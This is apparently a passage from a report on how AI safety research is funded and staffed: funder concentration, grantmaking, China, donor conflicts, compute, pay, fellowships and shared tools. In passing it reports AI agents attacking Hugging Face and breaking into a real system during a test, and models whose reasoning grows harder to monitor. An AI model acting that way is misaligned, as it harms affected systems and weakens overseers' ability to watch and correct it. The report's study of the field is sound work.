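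The figures for 2026 are partly guesses. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November, so its $250 million is an estimate. Without it, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down. Some rows also overlap. Moskovitz is personally providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and about $5 million of Lightcone Commons' first round, so his and Tuna's money makes up slightly more of the total than Coefficient Giving's row shows.

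Coefficient Giving's own report, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), gives commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The bulletin's figure for 2025 is higher, at $409 million, probably because it adds up the public grants of two funds, one of which may also cover other global catastrophes. If the $351 million figure is used instead, Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 is 69%.

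Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI $68 million over three, but these figures are commitments rather than spending. The public grants database omits some very large grants, including $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution.

In October 2026, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, published a map of about $2.9 billion in funding and attributed about 71% of it to Coefficient Giving. This is close to the bulletin's 72% for 2025, but her total counts projected funding the same as past grants, so it doesn't give any funder's share in a particular year. Fortune (2025) describes her earlier work, which traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Her criticism of the field is a reason to check what she chose to include, but the funder's own data support her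 main point about concentration.

### Companies, governments and other foundations

Frontier developers may spend as much on safety as Coefficient Giving does, but none seems to publish a safety budget. If each of the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four developers cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the companies would be spending about $370 million, and Coefficient Giving would have provided about 44% of company and philanthropic money combined in 2025. The cost per person is invented, so this estimate shows only how much Coefficient Giving's share depends on unpublished company spending.

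Developers have given much less to outside researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in late 2023. The fund had just over $10 million in all, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It has announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. But in October, the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

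Governments fund safety research too. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and several philanthropies. No public breakdown shows how much each contributed. The British government plans to spend £120 million on the institute itself. In the United States, two federal research agencies run AI Forge, a programme that offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

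A broader definition of safety would include other donors. The Ford, MacArthur and eight other foundations launched Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year programme on democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). That averages $100 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute. But counting all of it would only lower Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 from 54% to 51%.

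### How a grant is decided

An application usually goes to one member of the funder's staff, who investigates it and writes a recommendation for someone more senior. Hazell (2026) describes this process in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, drawing on two and a half years at Coefficient Giving. The investigator often changes the project, for instance by asking for a larger budget or making the second half of the money depend on results from the first.

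Grantmakers also look for projects that nobody has proposed. They decide which problem needs more work, write a description of an organisation that could tackle it, and try to persuade someone to found that organisation. The bulletin reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications.

Coefficient Giving has recently sped up grant approval. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

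Other funders combine more opinions. At the Long-Term Future Fund, an investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time assessors in its 2026 main round. It also lets about 40 people approve urgent grants from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each.

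In March, Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. It may already be too low, since Coefficient Giving alone now has 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams, according to the bulletin. If those 43 handle $1 billion a year between them, each is responsible for about $23 million.

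The shortage of grantmakers affects who gets money. Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them properly. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that the number of grantmakers had limited how much it funded. However, when his team looked for projects it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent ones were ready to start.

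Funders of small projects seem to have no such shortage of applicants. A separate funding round called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give in 2026 and received 581 applications. It funded 33 of them, or about 6%, and screened out 143. Many of the others may have been weak, but 91 had a reviewer's endorsement.

### Organisations that depend on a few decisions

MATS, the fellowship programme with the most papers in the conference count, began as a side project by students. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people per cohort, according to Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, quoted by Hazell. If a few people had decided differently in 2019, dozens of later papers might have had different authors.

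Coefficient Giving now commits much larger sums to new organisations. Its funding for Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, comes to $160 million. Among the other philanthropic funders on the bulletin's list, only Longview and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give at least that much to the whole field in 2026. In September, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which invites people to found safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

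Outside investigations of frontier developers depend partly on philanthropic grants. Redwood, which examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Berger, Coefficient Giving's CEO, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He argued that governments move too slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

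Berger has an obvious interest in this answer, but the history of funding gives it some support. The July version of the *AI safety funder bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the large funders had long been in the field. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. One foundation that had announced $20 million a year for AI safety later removed the plan from its website. Coefficient Giving's large share therefore partly results from other donors' reluctance.

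### China, where independent groups have little money

In China, safety research is growing without a large independent funder. The consultancy Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, though two single months are only a rough guide to a trend, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Universities housed 20 of the 28 research groups that Concordia considered most important, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one paper in ten.

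Nick Corvino argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk that the main obstacle to an independent Chinese safety field is a lack of money rather than a lack of concern. He says independent groups have "basically no money" and estimates Western philanthropy for AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year. EconoTimes points out that there are no published data on how much the Chinese groups receive, so the size of the gap is unknown.

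Chinese law makes it difficult to build a funder like Coefficient Giving. The 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and a 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Another 2016 law restricts foreign money. A foreign non-profit must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects must pass through the partner's bank account. ChinaTalk cites research by Shawn Shieh, who found that many Chinese non-profits once got 80–90% of their funding from abroad and now get about that share from domestic sources.

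Charitable giving is also smaller in China than in the United States. Chinese organisations received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion for American ones. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total but only 7% of the American total. Chinese donors mostly support established causes such as health and education, as the law encourages them to do.

These laws don't fully explain why there is so little private money. Seventy per cent of China's largest philanthropists gave to education, so some could presumably fund safety research at a university without creating an independent organisation. Corvino describes doctoral work on safety as also underfunded, which suggests few rich donors are interested in the subject.

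State support can produce papers, but it can less easily replace independent organisations. The Shanghai lab also develops AI models, so safety competes with other goals there. China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people who already worked at universities and state bodies. A Chinese graduate can study safety for a doctorate, but has few places to continue that work afterwards. If Coefficient Giving stopped its grants, Western universities might likewise keep publishing, but an organisation like Redwood would be in serious financial trouble.

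### Does one funder set the agenda?

Coefficient Giving openly steers research. In a call for technical proposals, it listed 21 research areas and starred its favourites (Open Philanthropy, 2025). It marked other areas with a dagger, warned that it would judge proposals on them more strictly, and encouraged anyone choosing between several areas to avoid them. A researcher who needs a grant has a clear reason to follow this advice.

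A funder has to choose what to support, and publishing its preferences saves applicants from writing hopeless proposals. But applicants who disagree have few other funders of similar size to turn to, so a topic that Coefficient Giving undervalues could remain small for years, even if the funder's reasons are careful and honest. Coefficient Giving's influence is probably strongest among non-profits, since most conference papers don't credit it and their topics were narrow anyway.

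The influence also extends to journalism about the field. *Transformer*, which covers AI policy, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Its reporters may still criticise Coefficient Giving, but a reader who consults a safety organisation, a policy group and a news article could be relying on three sources with the same funder.

Fortune reported that in 2025 David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. Showing who funded an organisation can't prove his claim, because people may distrust AI for other reasons, such as the risk of losing their jobs.

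Many AI safety grantmakers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In 2025 the head of CAIP, an American advocacy group that had failed to get funding, looked up the careers of staff at five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He argued that people with such similar backgrounds may favour the academic research they know over political work.

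He also argued that these funders learn slowly because they rarely find out whether a grant worked. A foundation that pays for mosquito nets can check whether malaria falls, but nobody can observe whether a policy paper made a future catastrophe less likely. When Open Philanthropy rejected CAIP's application, it praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes", and its letter included no scores or benchmarks. He proposed that funders score applications against written criteria, as many public agencies do, while keeping the right to overrule the scores.

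He had a stake in the argument as a rejected applicant, and Open Philanthropy did publish general criteria, but the lack of feedback is a real problem. Written scores would at least make it easier to see whether a funder treats similar applicants alike, though they can mislead. A lobbying group that earns points for meetings with politicians, for example, can hold more meetings without persuading anyone.

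### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Much of the new money comes from the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to the blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He also funds METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants table lists at least $775,000 from him to METR in 2026.

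The blog post criticises a similar arrangement at SaferAI, a group that rates developers and gets most of its funding from Tallinn. It accepts that SaferAI has lowered its ratings three times, which suggests that they are not simply favourable, but argues that a conflict of interest needs disclosure whatever the result. This seems right, because people may worry about losing a donor's support even if he never interferes.

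Personal ties add to the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

Funders have taken some steps to reduce these conflicts. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation give the shares to a malaria charity by default, so that their AI policy grants stay independent of the companies' success. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It pools money from more than a dozen donors and says none of them dominates. Astralis expects to raise about $100 million in 2026, so refusing money from these sources doesn't prevent a funder from growing, though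 it may become costly as more of the world's wealth comes from AI.

Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research organisation, objects to AI companies deciding what their charity is for. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she says in the Associated Press's *Anthropic announces ‘Claude Corps’ to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (2026). Claude Corps will spend $150 million on helping non-profits use AI, which shows that a company's AI-related donations don't necessarily pay for safety work.

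### The expected wave of donations

Anthropic has since listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation.

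Little of this money has reached safety organisations yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Donors may also prefer other causes, such as global health or animal welfare. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that wealth from leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $370 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

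TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a fall in AI shares would cut funding for scrutiny of AI companies just when scrutiny mattered more. The loss of funding is plausible, because donors who hold similar shares would become poorer at the same time, and developers might cut their own safety teams too. The claim that scrutiny would matter more is doubtful, since a crash might also slow the development of dangerous models.

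A shortage is less likely than it first appears because the amounts are so large. If Anthropic's shares fell by 90%, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $11 billion, six times what the bulletin expects philanthropists to give to AI safety in 2026. The greater danger is probably that donors choose other causes, or that organisations hire staff expecting money that then arrives late. Multi-year grants protect against short interruptions in funding, and the older donors' money doesn't come mainly from Anthropic shares.

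### More donors and more decision-makers

New donors could make funding less concentrated, but not if they all follow one adviser. Outside donors had given more than $300 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation by November 2025, mostly for global health, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*. Coefficient Giving now offers free advice to any major donor. If Anthropic's staff follow its advice on AI safety, the number of donors will grow much faster than the number of people choosing what to fund.

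Regranting spreads out funding decisions by letting people other than the donor choose where the money goes. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, almost all of them that year. The grants averaged about $7,200, and some were for biosecurity. Coefficient Giving made 232 grants in 2025, averaging $1.8 million. BlueDot gives beginners another place to apply, but it relies partly on a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving and has taken over that funder's programme for people changing careers.

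Moskovitz's money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund similarly reaches projects that his own foundation's staff might not have chosen. The fund had estimated that it would distribute $14 million to $28 million in the main round, but its assessors recommended about $63 million. The fund's chief executive acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some assessors, and that some recommended applications didn't go forward. In October the fund withdrew support for one researcher over public statements it considered contrary to its values.

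Independent sources of funding would protect the field better. In September, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, with no geographic restriction on applicants. That is at most about €17 million a year, less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, but it could keep several small organisations running if the largest funder turned them down.

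## Why research gathers where models, pay and mentors are

A donor can pay a safety researcher's salary but can't grant access to the internals of a closed model like GPT-6 Astra, and experienced supervisors are hard to find even with money to pay them. Researchers also need computing power and permission to publish. Frontier developers control much of this, so people who want to do certain kinds of safety research have good reason to work for them, regardless of who funds the rest of the field.

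### Model internals and training data

Anyone with an account can read what a model writes. Its developer can also examine the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and knows what data it was trained on.

Seeing inside a model is becoming more important. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who can only read a model's output will therefore miss more of what it is doing.

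Lindsey's team at Anthropic looks for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and traces unwanted actions to their causes. It worked on the company's investigations of the cybersecurity incidents described earlier. Outsiders couldn't have done this part of the work, because it required access to the internals of the models involved.

For many other questions, outsiders can use open-weight models, which they can study without special access from the developer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* used one from Meta. According to MATS, the paper came out of a MATS fellowship and won a conference award. The researchers gave the model pairs of texts that differed only in whether the answer showed some behaviour, such as flattery, and averaged the differences in its activations. Adding this average to the activations while the model wrote a new answer made the behaviour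 more likely, and subtracting it made the behaviour less likely.

| Question | What the researcher needs | Possible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a chatbot give dangerous advice? | An account | Yes, if the terms of use allow it |
| Can activations reveal that a model is lying? | Open weights | Yes, for open models |
| Which training data caused a behaviour? | The data and the means to retrain | Mostly for small models |
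| Why did Claude break into a real system during a test? | That model's internals and logs | No |
| Do a company's monitors catch its own agents misbehaving? | Internal records | No |

A method that works on an open model may fail on a more capable closed one, and often only the closed model's developer can check. Outside researchers can therefore invent a technique without learning whether it works on the models where it matters most.

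### Computing power and paid use of AI

Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips. Training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Most safety research doesn't involve training such a model, but researchers now rely on AI agents to write code and run experiments, and using these agents heavily is also expensive.

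OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values its median researcher's use of AI in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% from September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. The table compares this with the computing budgets of two fellowships, assuming 21 working days a month:

| Researcher | Budget or use | Per working day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 90th percentile | $23,000 a day | $23,000 |
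| OpenAI, median | $2,400 a day | $2,400 |
| Anthropic safety fellow | about $15,000 a month | about $700 |
| MATS fellow, winter 2027 | $24,000 for 12 weeks | $400 |

A heavy user at OpenAI uses up nearly a MATS fellow's entire budget in a day. The federal AI Forge awards of about $1.5 million are large by academic standards, but each would cover the median OpenAI researcher's use for only two and a half years, with nothing left for salaries.

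List prices exaggerate the gap somewhat, since OpenAI presumably runs its own models for less than it charges customers. But its figures cover only coding agents, while a fellow's budget also has to pay for experiments. The median is for all of OpenAI's research, so its safety researchers may use more or less.

When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. Outside groups without similar budgets are likely to fall behind, even if their ideas are just as good.

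### Salaries and moves to companies

Anthropic pays its safety fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, according to Business Today, or about $200,000 at an annual rate. The median American professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much, Celia Ford writes in Transformer's newsletter.

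Several well-known academics have recently moved to AI companies. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left university jobs for Google DeepMind and the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's group for economic and policy research. Google DeepMind also hired the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of 3,555 safety and ethics papers described earlier.

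Ford thinks access may attract researchers even more than money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI, argued that decisions made inside companies will matter more for the future of AI than most people realise. Those decisions are hard to understand or influence from a university.

Universities still have plenty of students who want to study safety. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics regarded the field as "very fringe" until quite recently, but it has since become popular in computer science departments. This helps explain how people with no known tie to a safety organisation can write most of the conference papers while companies and non-profits do a growing share of the work that needs large budgets.

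Anthropic pays its safety fellows less than some of its other fellows. In 2027 it will pay fellows in science, philosophy and related fields between $100,000 and $167,000 for four months of helping Claude reason better, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* (2026). A safety fellow gets roughly $65,000 for the same period. Some of the difference reflects experience, since the better-paid fellowships generally require a doctorate or similar research experience and the safety fellowships don't.

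Non-profits can compete on pay if they have rich donors. MATS now offers residencies of 6 to 24 months at $155,000 to $285,000 a year, with no preset limit on computing (Larkin, 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*). It takes at most 30 residents a year, so it can keep only a few people from working at AI companies.

Companies can also move existing staff into safety research. OpenAI's recorded working time on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026, partly because researchers moved from other projects. These researchers already had access to models and computing power that a newcomer from a university would lack.

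### Permission to publish

Company researchers usually need their employer's permission to publish. Strauss and colleagues found that company teams now share fewer results, which suggests that this permission has become harder to get. In November, 80,000 Hours (2026) complained of "fresh clauses gagging staff" at AI companies. Ford notes that people at the leading companies are surprisingly open, even in criticising their employers, but she expects some subjects to remain off limits.

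Researchers with less access often have more freedom to publish. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, and the programme aims to produce work they can publish. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced a paper or other public output. OpenAI's fellows get credits for its models but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Each fellow must produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset.

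Fellows still depend on a company for mentors, and many hope for a job there. Between 25% and 50% of Anthropic's earlier fellows received an offer. A fellow with a good chance of an offer might hesitate to choose a project that would embarrass the company, even if nobody discourages it.

A few outsiders, such as METR's team inside Anthropic, get both deep access and some freedom to publish. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow some embedded evaluators too.

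### Legal risk and safe harbours

Researchers also take a risk when they test a company's model without an invitation. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for help making one. The company's automated filters can flag this request as misuse, and the company may suspend the account. The terms of use may also forbid the test, which leaves the researcher open to a lawsuit.

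Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two voluntary commitments in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules for reporting their findings. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to block their accounts. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

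Critics might worry that criminals would pose as researchers. The legal promise limits this risk fairly well, because a company could still sue anyone who broke the rules or caused harm. The technical promise is harder to keep, because the company has to decide whose accounts to leave open before it knows how they will be used. If it chooses the researchers itself, it may favour people it already knows. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested letting universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or giving suspended users a proper appeal.

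Since 2022, American prosecutors have had instructions not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it isn't clear that a test for racial bias counts as security research.

A safe harbour would probably help independent researchers most, since large universities have lawyers and commissioned testers have contracts. It would make the first row of the earlier table safer to study, but it wouldn't give anyone a closed model's activations or a company's logs.

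### Getting into the field

Many newcomers enter through a fellowship. The 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 went through a long selection process, according to an unsigned analysis of its records, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed a first screening by a language model | 1,991 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 |
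| Invited to a test or interview, or ranked | 519 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 (5.7%) |

Language models also graded the second stage, which removed more people than any other. Mentors therefore never considered almost two thirds of the applicants.

Some other programmes are even more selective. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, typically accepts about 3% of applicants. Anthropic's programme accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, according to a roadmap that Larkin cites, while part-time remote programmes accept closer to 20%.

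MATS has grown, but applications have grown faster:

| MATS cohort | Applications | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | No figure | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2025 | 878 | about 80 | about 40 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, applications and mentors both grew about two and a half times, while the number of fellows grew by half. The application counts come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The other figures come from the programme's accounts of its cohorts, including MATS for the first row, MATS (2025) for the third and MATS's *Summer 2026* for the last.

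This seems to be only partly a shortage of mentors. According to MATS, 87 people offered to mentor in winter 2025 and asked for a total of 223 fellows. Fewer than half of those mentors took part, with about 80 fellows. MATS had a panel of advisers choose the mentors, so it was partly short of mentors it considered good enough. Money, housing and office space may also have limited the cohort. The falling number of fellows per mentor is hard to interpret, because several mentors can share one project.

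The shortage of supervisors is clearer after the fellowship. By one estimate, research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 alumni in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Safety organisations have few senior staff to train new hires, so they prefer people who can already work alone. They most trust a recommendation from someone they know who has worked with the applicant.

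MATS now runs three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). This will create more places, but it could also leave more people waiting for jobs unless enough alumni become supervisors.

### What mentors choose to teach

Newcomers can only work on what mentors offer. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly by December 2026, and labelled each by theme. Garg sees every project as a bet on what the field will need.

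SPAR, a part-time programme, listed 137 projects on a wide range of topics for spring 2026. In one, two Berkeley researchers planned to look for signs of deception and power-seeking in a model's activations and stop the model before it acted. In another, a mentor at Sentinel Bio wanted to study how governments regulate other industries to learn how they should regulate the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

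The people who select mentors can change which topics newcomers research. In winter 2025, MATS deliberately reduced its share of interpretability projects and added more on evaluations and on overseeing and controlling AI. Interpretability was the most common topic in the conference papers described earlier, and control was one of the rarest, so a small group of selectors pushed newcomers towards neglected work.

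### What fellows do next

People in the field often say that about 80% of fellows stay in it. MATS used to report this figure for its alumni from before 2025, and now says that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The drop could mean that older alumni have left the field or that recent ones are still looking for jobs.

Richards reports an earlier version of the figure from a 2024 survey, in which 78% of respondents were working on alignment, 29% of them independently. The independent group could include both well-funded researchers and people between jobs. Only 72 people answered, 46% of those eligible, and alumni who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. The true share working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90%, if all of them were.

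Even the alumni found their jobs hard to classify. MATS reports that three said they worked on AI capabilities, but one of them described the job as "alignment and pretraining" at Anthropic and another was working on start-ups meant to improve safety.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships and also found that roughly 80% worked in AI safety. Most of these people were at non-profits. About 4.5% of the whole group worked at frontier developers but outside their safety teams. The data include current fellows and omit anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention it. The analysis relied partly on AI tools, and its author judged who worked in safety without a formal definition.

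About 11% of alumni also stayed in the field by doing another fellowship. The share was 20% for ERA, a programme in Cambridge, and 7% for MATS. Another fellowship may be a sensible way to learn, but it isn't a permanent job.

People who apply for a safety fellowship are already interested in safety, and some would have found similar work without it, so better data wouldn't show how many fellows entered the field because of a programme.

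### How small advantages grow

In a 1968 paper, *The Matthew Effect in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, and even for work they wrote together. Recognition brings money, good colleagues and time for research, which help scientists produce more and gain more recognition. This process, called cumulative advantage, is one possible reason for the pattern described by Lotka's law, in which a few authors write many of the papers.

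Nina Panickssery's career shows how this can work in AI safety. In summer 2023 she was a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger, a well-known researcher at Anthropic. With others, they wrote the paper on steering Llama 2, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at a leading language-technology conference. Anthropic then hired her as a research scientist, and she has since mentored several groups of fellows.

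She may well have succeeded without the fellowship. MATS also chose to feature her, so her career doesn't show what happens to a typical fellow. But each step plausibly helped her reach the next. A known mentor makes readers and employers pay attention, a published paper is evidence that someone can finish a project, and a job at a frontier developer gives a researcher the experience and access that a good mentor needs.

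Such help can add up quickly. In an invented example, two equally able people apply for one fellowship, and chance decides who gets it. To become a mentor, each must then publish a paper, find a research job and be chosen to supervise others. If the fellow has a 75% chance at each step and the other person 50%, the fellow has a 42% chance of becoming a mentor and choosing the next generation, more than three times the other person's 12.5%.

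### Do the most able people simply win?

The alternative explanation is that mentors choose fellows who would have done better than other applicants anyway. If so, the fellows' later success is weak evidence of the value of a mentor's name. MATS's records give some support to both explanations.

Applicants' publication records predict fairly consistently how mentors will rate their work during the fellowship, according to an unsigned analysis (MATS, 2026). This is consistent with good selection, but it also means that people who already have papers are more likely to get the help that leads to more papers.

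The evidence for using a coding test to select applicants is weaker. Accepted applicants had higher scores than rejected ones in 70% to 78% of pairwise comparisons, but among those accepted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. This was true in three cohorts, and the analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

But the test may be better than this makes it look. If a basketball team only accepts tall people, height won't predict much about which of them plays best, though it still matters for getting that good. Similarly, most fellows had decent scores, and those with low scores probably got in because of other strengths.

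All the information in the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. The ratings are rough, since mentors tended to score a fellow as good or bad at everything. Selection therefore seems to work, but not precisely enough to separate the last person admitted from many who narrowly missed out.

Connections also help people get in. Of all types of reference, one from an AI safety organisation best predicted that mentors would rank an applicant, but it only weakly predicted later performance after accounting for other information. Someone who has already worked in the field can get such a reference much more easily than an equally good engineer from outside it.

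MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* describes an alumni survey in which people most often credited the programme with connections and a stronger CV, rather than with developing their skills directly. Only 123 people replied, probably the more successful ones, but they should know what helped them succeed. Their answer fits cumulative advantage better than the idea that a fellowship only selects or trains the best.

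Applicants rejected by MATS can still get in later. Those who reapply do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them pass the early stages. They may have improved, or the less promising applicants may have given up.

A fairer test would compare people who narrowly succeeded with people who narrowly failed. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) did this for young Dutch scientists in *The Matthew effect in science funding*. Those just above the cut-off for a grant received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it, although reviewers had given both groups nearly the same scores. This was partly because the unsuccessful group applied for less funding afterwards.

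MATS could run a similar comparison with its summer 2026 applicants, of whom 126 received offers and 63 were on the waiting list. The numbers are small, and some people on the waiting list will get into other programmes. But if those near the top of the list have published and found research jobs by 2029 about as often as the last people to get offers, a place at MATS probably matters less than its alumni think.

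## Volunteers and the upkeep of shared tools

Newcomers who don't get a fellowship can still contribute to safety research, because anyone can propose a change to open-source software. Volunteers also write introductory guides, keep directories of organisations and check one another's forum posts, as readers did with McAleese's staff count. Participants in hackathons and part-time programmes such as AI Safety Camp produce prototypes and early papers, often without pay.

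Other researchers depend most directly on the software. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for testing language models. According to the institute, Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own program, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. Inspect Evals is a separate collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. Its users include the research organisations METR and RAND, and the British and American government institutes.

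### A few regulars and many one-time contributors

The Language Model Evaluation Harness is a collection of tests from the non-profit EleutherAI. In the year to May 2025, 158 people changed its code, according to Ecosyste.ms, which gathers data on open-source projects. Two of them made 131 of the 390 commits (saved sets of changes), while 111 made just one each.

Contributions to TransformerLens, a library for studying model internals, are similarly concentrated. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / TransformerLensOrg / TransformerLens issue stats* records 102 proposed changes from 36 people over about a year. One maintainer proposed 43 of them, and 21 people proposed one each.

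The table also covers proposed changes to Inspect itself up to about September 2025, using data from Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*. It combines two accounts that appear to belong to the same person.

| Tool | Contributors | Top person's share | Top two people's share | Contributed once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language Model Evaluation Harness | 158 | 24% | 34% | 70% |
| TransformerLens | 36 | 42% | 47% | 58% |
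| Inspect | about 150 | 41% | 62% | No figure |

A small minority of contributors does most of the work on these shared tools, as on Wikipedia and in most open-source software. The most active tenth of contributors made 54% of the commits to the harness, and four of the 36 people who proposed changes to TransformerLens proposed 55% of them. Seventy percent of the harness's contributors contributed only once, compared with the 61% that Lotka's law predicts and the 78% in Roytburg and Miller's conference data.

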